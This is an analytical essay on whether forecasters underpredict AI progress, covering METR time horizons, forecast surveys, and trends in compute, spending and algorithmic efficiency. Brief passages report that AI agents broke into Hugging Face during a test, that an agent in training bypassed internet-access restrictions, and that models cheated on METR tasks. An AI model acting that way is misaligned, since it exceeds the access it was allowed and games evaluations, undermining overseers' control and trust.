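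Premise 1 holds for some of these cases, but compute and investment weren't always what surprised forecasters. Cotra was most surprised by algorithms, and in the Metaculus and Davidson cases the surprise may have been more about what the inputs achieved than about the inputs themselves.

### How much bias a compute slowdown would remove

If growth in physical compute slowed from 3.6x a year to the 2.8x Cotra assumed, while algorithms kept improving at 3.0x a year, effective compute would grow 8.3x a year. A three-year forecast using her growth rates would still be too low by a factor of roughly 12, compared with 26 before the slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, the slowdown would remove a little under a quarter of the error.

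Compute's share of the error depends on which growth estimates are used. Replacing the 3.6x for compute with the 5x a year that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models raises the share to about two-fifths. The 3.0x for algorithms is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher recent estimate, and faster algorithmic progress would make compute's share smaller. If algorithms keep improving at 3.0x a year, compute growth would have to fall to 1.2x a year to remove all the bias from forecasts that use Cotra's rates.

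Defenders of the fading argument can reasonably reply that algorithmic progress may itself depend on growing compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and more compute lets them run more and larger experiments. If compute grew more slowly, algorithmic progress might slow too, and the compute slowdown would then remove more of the bias than the calculation suggests.

Hernandez and Brown thought that rising investment probably mattered to the progress they measured. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through public offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. They also cited economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If better algorithms are also getting harder to find, keeping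 up the same rate of progress takes more and more research.

To see how much the reply could matter, suppose that algorithmic gains, in orders of magnitude, rise and fall in exact proportion to growth in compute, which is an extreme assumption. If compute growth slowed to 2.8x a year, algorithmic progress would slow to 2.4x and effective compute would grow 6.6x. A little over half of the original error would remain. Compute growth would have to fall to 2.0x a year to remove the error completely, compared with 1.2x if algorithmic progress were independent of compute.

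The investment figures don't show how strongly progress depends on chips, because the money also paid for researchers. If progress depends mostly on how many researchers are looking for better methods, a chip shortage would slow it much less than a loss of funding.

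## Whether extrapolating known trends prevents surprise

AI's growth trends are far better known now than they were in 2021. Anyone can extend the line on METR's time-horizon chart, and a forecaster who does so has already allowed for fast growth. If most forecasters now do this, premise 5 is false, and a slowdown would make their forecasts too high instead of removing the bias.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

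In late 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people took part. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI. The group already took fast progress seriously, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong solution by human experts. Annualised revenue is December's revenue multiplied by twelve.

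| Question | Level at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
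| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than Hypermind's had in 2021. On the four tests with percentage scores, their errors average +6.6 points, compared with Hypermind's +11.6. They still underpredicted on average, but mostly because of Cybench. Without it, their average error is +2.1 points.

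The forecasters were slightly less accurate on FrontierMath than their overall median suggests. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The overall median was almost exactly right partly because these errors offset each other.

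A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Slower growth in compute wouldn't correct that misjudgement about publicity. Others, even in a group this interested in AI progress, said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend in scores.

Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That is still well short of the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew 4.8x. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the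 answer. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts had been too high for almost every benchmark and far too low for revenue, the opposite of the errors people usually expect.

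She then forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Of the 19 tasks in METR's data that take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

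Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to pure extrapolation. The best score was 154, it had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she predicted 169. GPT-6 Astra matched her prediction and Claude Fable 5.2 beat it by five points, although Epoch AI's new way of calculating the index may explain some of the gap.

In August she reviewed ten less numerical forecasts in another Planned Obsolescence (2026) post. AI systems had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which she had given about an 80% chance. She had given a 20% chance to AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and she considered that forecast beaten "in spirit" because AI systems had proved enough new theorems. She had also given a 20% chance to an AI agent organising a wedding, which nobody had yet seen. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster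 than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video about on schedule. The evidence is informal because she relied heavily on two AI models to check the forecasts. She notes, too, that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

### One trend, several forecasts

To extrapolate a time horizon, a forecaster needs a starting value and a doubling time:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time)

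On METR's revised task suite, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 196.5 days, it would double 2.05 times in the roughly 402 days from that release to the end of 2026. That would multiply it by 4.1, to 22 hours.

But the doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes. METR calculated it for the full series, for models released since 2023, and for models released since 2024. It also published the equivalent figures for the old suite, on which Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes.

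| Models included | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, old suite | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours | 195.8 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 45 hours | 165.3 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 124 hours | 108.9 days | 62 hours |

All six forecasts extrapolate METR's data, yet the highest is about six times the lowest. The trend steepened after 2024 as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, so a long window has more data but averages the old pace with the new one. A short window captures the new pace but includes few models, and METR re-estimated only 14 on the new suite.

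Cotra's numbers fit this table well. In January she extrapolated the trend since 2019 to a little under 20 hours, then raised that to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours is about what the trend since 2023 gives on the new suite, and her revised guess of over 100 hours is close to what the trend since 2024 gives. Her range therefore included the faster pace, but she gave it too little weight.

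The choice of task suite also affects the forecast. On the trend since 2024, switching from the old tasks to the new ones doubles the forecast, even though the models are the same. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's faster new trend and the strong results of new models as reasons for shortening its timelines.

METR's March correction makes much less difference. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 to about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file. If the doubling times stay the same, the three new-suite forecasts fall to about 20, 41 and 114 hours. Uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect. METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, and varying only the doubling time across that interval gives forecasts from 29 to 71 hours.

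### The expert panel's forecast

The LEAP panel had all of this evidence available when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed it between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

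Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months, roughly the pace of METR's full series. At the pace since 2023, the horizon would have reached almost 6 hours. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the comparison is reasonable. But the Mythos figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

The panel's longer forecast departs further from the trend. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027 even at METR's slowest doubling time. These forecasters either expected a slowdown or gave the trend little weight. They could be right if progress slows sharply. Premise 5 describes them much better than it describes the AI Digest respondents.

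### The limits of METR's tasks

These forecasts are all hard to check. Every year-end forecast in the table is above 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until November. According to Metavert, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

With so few hard tasks, the method can produce odd results. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved its performance but made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

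Different ways of scoring cheating widen the range further. Metavert lists three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. Depending on which rule is used, a forecast of 24 hours could be too high by a factor of about two or too low by a factor of more than ten.

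METR's November suite offers a better check because its tasks are longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, and the result came well before the end of the year. On the new suite, the trend since 2019 would have predicted about 14 hours for Astra's September release, the trend since 2023 about 24, and the trend since 2024 about 49. The trend since 2024 came closest to 40 hours. But the working-week figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't enough to determine how far off any forecast was.

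### When the pace changes

A forecaster who always extends the latest trend will miss every change of pace until enough new data arrive to reveal it.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a recent case in which extrapolating a trend led to a large underprediction. It concerns the tasks a model can do without first writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that the 50% time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, five months after the data ended, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because they had almost run out of tasks hard enough to test Astra, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

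The next change in the trend could be a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that time horizons have recently grown about 10x a year, up from about 3.3x before 2024, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If that happens, someone who extends the fast trend for a year past the change will forecast a horizon about three times too long.

### Scores that follow an S-curve

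Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%, so they tend to climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Steady progress underneath can therefore produce errors in both directions. A common way to model this is to assume that the log-odds of success rise by a constant amount:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

Suppose a score starts at 10% and its log-odds rise by 1.1 a year. The score will then reach 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years. A forecaster who expects each year's gain to match the previous year's will predict 40% when the score reaches 50%, 75% when it reaches 75%, and 100% when it reaches 90%. The forecaster goes from underpredicting to overpredicting even though the log-odds rise at a constant rate.

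The AI Digest results are consistent with this. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%, or 72% after o3. Some respondents knew about S-curves but still misjudged when this one would flatten. They expected the score to rise quickly to about 90%, but it stopped at 81%. With only three benchmarks, the pattern might be chance, but anyone checking whether underprediction has ended should avoid mistaking a benchmark's ceiling for a slowdown in AI.

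### Quantities without a long record

People can extrapolate a trend only if someone has measured it for long enough. The AI Digest respondents had a short record and an outdated starting figure for revenue, and almost no data on some risks. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI raised it. Many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with these kinds of weapons.

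An accurate trend can also mislead forecasters when they apply it to a different kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers large software-engineering (SWE) jobs that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and inexpensive to check. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on these jobs to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but came to believe it was about 20 times as long. On such jobs an AI agent can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. If the horizon doubles every four months, his error equals about nine months of progress. The figure of 20 is his tentative estimate, based partly on private experiments. He thinks the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, so applying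 METR's trend there would overpredict what AI can do.

### Signs of over-correction

If forecasters have raised their expectations too far, results should be lower than their forecasts on average across a complete set of questions, including benchmarks that are far from their ceilings. Results should also fall below forecasters' ranges more often than above them. A few misses by famous optimists would not be enough to show that forecasters in general expect too much.

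*AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Whether it also overestimated the growth of time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model.

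Naam's evidence of overprediction is stronger for work outside benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover a short period and only one company, but the comparison avoids benchmark ceilings.

The 2026 AI Digest survey should provide a broader test because it covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). It closed on 25 January, before Opus 4.6 came out but after the faster trend had become widely known during the previous year. Final results will not be available until the end of the year. If the medians are too low again on most benchmarks, even these well-informed forecasters will not have adjusted enough. If the medians are too high on benchmarks where scores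 still have plenty of room to rise, premise 5 will have failed for this group.

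## Growth in training compute and investment

Premise 2 of the fading argument is that growth in inputs will slow. Training compute, which has one of the longest records of any input, has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or 5x a year. Epoch AI writes on its trends page that this growth appears set to continue through 2030, but some of its analysts have argued separately that the pace can't last.

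### Longer runs, better chips and more money

Epoch AI's separate estimates allow a rough split of this growth among more chips, longer runs and better chips, though its trends page doesn't give one. It estimates that training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. The remaining factor in the 5x growth is therefore 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.49), or about 2.4x a year.

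| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total, in OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training runs | 1.4x | 21% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49x | 25% |
| More money for chips running at once (remainder) | 2.4x | 54% |
| Training compute | 5x | 100% |

Multiplying the first and third factors should give the growth in the cost of a training run. The product is 3.4x, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5x, so the split is at least consistent.

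This breakdown is still only approximate. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, compared with a fifth in this breakdown.

### Missing data on recent models

Nobody outside the companies knows whether training compute is still growing 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. There appears to be no published estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026, so the 5x figure is an extrapolation for the most recent models.

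Each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before it. That trend would have put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that it probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. The other reason was that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute, by training them to reason.

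The shortage didn't last. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the same run would have used roughly 15% of its chips. Josh You nevertheless expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. GPT-5's lower training compute could therefore be a temporary dip or the start of slower growth, and it is hard to say which without figures for the 2026 models.

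### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer who starts a long training run must mostly use the chips and methods available at the start. A competitor who starts later can use better ones and may finish with a better model on the same day. If a run would take longer than a certain time, the developer does better to start it later.

Epoch AI estimates that limit at 8.6 months, assuming that algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x. A simple formula gives the same figure:

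longest worthwhile run, in years = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715

At those rates, a month's delay improves the run's chips and methods by about 12%. A month is also about 12% of an 8.6-month run, so at that length the gain from waiting equals the loss of training time. For a longer run, the gain is greater than the loss.

If training runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval is wide partly because only 38 models have known training times. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless developers add chips faster.

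The limit on run length also depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved only 2x a year, developers would gain less by waiting, and the longest worthwhile run would be about 12 months. A slowdown in algorithmic progress would therefore let runs lengthen for about another year, which would raise training compute and partly hide the slowdown.

### How much of its capacity a developer can use

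Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

As an illustration, suppose that a developer's total capacity grows 2.5x a year and the compute for its largest training run grows 5x. The run's share of capacity then doubles every year. If it starts at 10%, it will be 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three, and it will reach 100% after:

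years = ln(1 ÷ 0.10) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5) = 3.3

Once a single training run uses all of a developer's chips, training compute can grow only as fast as the developer's capacity. In practice the limit would come sooner, because the developer also needs chips to serve customers. If a single run could use at most half of the chips, training compute would reach the limit in 2.3 years.

The example is sensitive to how fast capacity grows. The 2.5x figure is for worldwide sales of new chips, whereas a developer's capacity depends on all the chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025.

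| Growth in capacity per year | Growth in the run's share per year | Years from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2x | 3.3 |
| 3x | 1.67x | 4.5 |
| 4x | 1.25x | 10.3 |

A developer whose capacity grows 4x a year could sustain 5x annual growth in training compute for about a decade, but it would need a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half.

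If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Once they could no longer increase their share, growing 4x a year would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion by 2029, roughly 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

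However, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because even with flat spending, developers would add chips every year, and newer chips would be better.

### Lead times

Developers may also slow down before they run out of chips to take over. In 2025 Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argued that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Instead, they will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next. Investors have to wait longer for those results when the increase is larger.

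| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

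From these estimates, they concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and they thought this was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. They thought training compute could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

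So far spending has sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Edelman and Ho gave Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW), as one example of a long lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. But Epoch AI now expects the site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as much computing power as the largest data centre today.

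Epoch AI also finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses as much power as about a million American homes, in about two years. That is at the short end of Edelman and Ho's range. But analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley find that construction now takes up to three years, as the Taiwanese financial journalist 莊 reports in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽*. The longest lead times in the table are for investments several times larger than OpenAI's current budget, so the main test of the argument is still to come.

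### Power, memory and chip supply

Even well-funded data centres can't always get electricity on time. In August Morgan Stanley projected that US data centres would be 38 GW short of power between 2026 and 2028, before counting new ways of getting power to sites faster. *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some regions already had waits of five to seven years for a grid connection. By late September the bank put the shortfall at 57 GW, or 30–40%, according to The Tribune's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*. The two estimates may not cover the same things.

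Local opposition has delayed or stopped $286 billion of US data center projects since 2025, and Morgan Stanley finds that opposition increases faster than project size. New York, Delaware and Maine have adopted or proposed size thresholds of 20 to 100 megawatts, while the sites best suited to huge training runs use a gigawatt or more. Developers could split a run across several smaller sites, but that is less efficient.

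Texas has ordered an audit of data-centre projects waiting for grid connections. The state's queue exceeded 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. That is several times what anyone plans to build nationwide, so many of the requests are probably speculative, and the queue is a poor measure of real demand.

After the US midterm elections in November, Morgan Stanley moved a fifth of its projected 2028 data-centre capacity to 2029, mainly because it expected new rules in states such as Texas and Ohio. It expected delays rather than cancellations, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast*.

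Memory is another constraint, mostly through higher prices. Its share of the cost of Nvidia's Blackwell systems has risen from a few per cent to nearly 10%, and in the next generation, Vera Rubin, it is about 25%. 莊 cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $49 billion with Vera Rubin chips, compared with $35 billion for an earlier Blackwell model. The newer chips also do more work per unit of power, so the price of computation may still fall, but some of the growth in spending is due to more expensive parts.

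Chip supply depends partly on advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Morgan Stanley's Asian technology team expects packaging capacity to grow by about 50% in 2028, from 250,000 to 374,000 wafers a month, according to *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. That would allow the supply of computing power to keep growing, particularly as each chip improves, but probably not to double or triple every year.

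### Capital spending

Hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, have nearly doubled their capital spending, from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The average forecast is about $1.1 trillion for 2027, with little change through 2030.

In a widely reported Morgan Stanley forecast, growth also slows sharply in 2028, but the reported numbers vary. The bank's own figures, in *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026), cover the five largest US technology companies. Other versions include neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

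| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, August | Five largest US technology companies | Nearly $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 17% |
| Morgan Stanley, September (金融界) | Described as four hyperscalers | $917 billion | $1.47 trillion | $1.64 trillion | 12% |
| Morgan Stanley, September (The Tribune) | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Up 93% | Up 61% | Up 14% | 14% |
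| Analysts' average (Vanguard) | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 9% |

The $917 billion must cover more than four companies, probably including neoclouds. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for this year at $720–740 billion. All four forecasts still have spending growth falling in 2028 to about a third of its 2027 rate or less.

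Slower growth in spending doesn't mean equally slow growth in compute. If chips keep their share of spending and performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49x a year, the growth rates reported by The Tribune imply that the computing power bought each year would grow by these factors:

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 93% | 2.9x |
| 2027 | 61% | 2.4x |
| 2028 | 14% | 1.7x |

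The 1.7x estimate could be too low, because Morgan Stanley's Asian team expects spending on AI chips to outgrow total spending in 2028. It could be too high if memory stays expensive. If growth fell to 1.7x, a forecaster still using the growth rates in Bio Anchors would stop underpredicting progress only if algorithmic progress slowed too. Training compute could also outgrow chip purchases for a while, as developers take a larger share of the world's chips.

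The forecasts assume that companies can pay. The four companies that Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion in free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, over the past 12 months, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than they brought in, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year before, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times.

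Investors reacted badly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day, though weak growth in its search business also contributed (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The cost of insuring Meta's debt had already reached a record (The Korea Times, *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil*, 2026). If lenders lose confidence, which could happen well before 2028, companies that depend on borrowing can't keep increasing their spending.

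Demand is the main reason to think they will keep spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and Microsoft's rose 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which makes a sudden cut harder. Amazon, Google and other companies have said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald expects the four companies' total to reach about $1 trillion.

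### How earlier predictions of a slowdown turned out

Companies kept buying chips after headlines in late 2024 declared that scaling was over. The headlines were partly right about pre-training, as GPT-5 showed. But capital spending rose by $361 billion in 2026 on Vanguard's figures, about twice the 2025 increase. Lee had expected a smaller increase than in 2025.

The four companies that Fitzgerald follows have also raised their own spending plans for this year, from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by 9% and 10% in July, but mainly because hardware had become more expensive, so the higher forecasts don't necessarily mean more compute.

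In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and the top of the four companies' combined range fell for the first time this year. The cut was tiny, but it resulted from a supply shortage, as people who expect a slowdown had predicted.

Growth in the computing power of new chips has already slowed, from about 6x a year to 2.5x after 2023, yet forecasters kept underpredicting many AI results in 2025 and 2026. This is only weak evidence against the fading argument, because leading developers were taking a growing share of the chips and their own compute grew faster than the total.

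The evidence for premise 2 is therefore stronger for the late 2020s than for next year. Training runs can't lengthen indefinitely, and a few developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips. But spending plans for 2027 are still rising, and predictions of an imminent slowdown have a poor record.

### Pauses and proposals to slow down

Developers can also slow down by choice. In August OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

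OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent it was training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's plan to pause all other training of its most capable models. But by late November, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

If training compute grows 5x a year, stopping all growth for two weeks leaves it only about 6% lower than it would have been. A pause would have to last much longer to affect forecasts.

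*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a longer slowdown. AI companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. From January 2027, each company would use at most 15% of its compute for research and development that makes AI more capable, and shift the rest to customers and safety research. The limit would cover experiments, generating training data, training new models, and running the AI agents that help with this work.

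They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any detail.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In their hypothetical disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. Cutting that share to 15% would reduce the compute used for this purpose by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute keeps growing 4x a year, that amount would return to its original level after about 13 months. The calculation leaves out any effect on algorithms.

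A cap of this kind would lower research compute once, without lowering its growth rate afterwards. Forecasts made before the cap would be about a year too early, so some people would overpredict for the first time. Forecasters who extended the old growth rate from the new, lower level could still be right.

If the cap were lifted, the company would still own all of its chips and could return to 64% almost at once, a jump that would normally take a year. Anyone who had extrapolated from the years under the cap would then underpredict. Such an error is much less likely after a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or power.

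## Gains in algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows more slowly, better methods could still keep effective compute rising quickly. But researchers know much less about the growth of algorithmic efficiency than about the growth of compute. Their central estimates of efficiency growth range from about 2x to 60x a year, partly because different researchers measure different things.

### How researchers measure efficiency

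Researchers still measure efficiency as Hernandez and Brown did, by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. By 2026, matching its pre-training performance took one 700th as much training compute, an efficiency gain of about 2.5x a year.

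Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the level of performance used as the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so new methods seem to save little. Old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes new methods seem to account for nearly all the improvement.

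Few researchers can afford to retrain large language models, so most estimate efficiency gains from the training compute, test scores and release dates of released models. Some draw a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute. Others fit a statistical model to all the data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few data points for either method.

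Researchers who work this way can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data, because both let a developer reach the same score with less compute. "Algorithmic efficiency" therefore usually includes both.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI, an AI safety research institute, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that would come from better methods alone, with compute held fixed. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the models that need less compute exist and anyone can test them. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to estimate how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone used with them.

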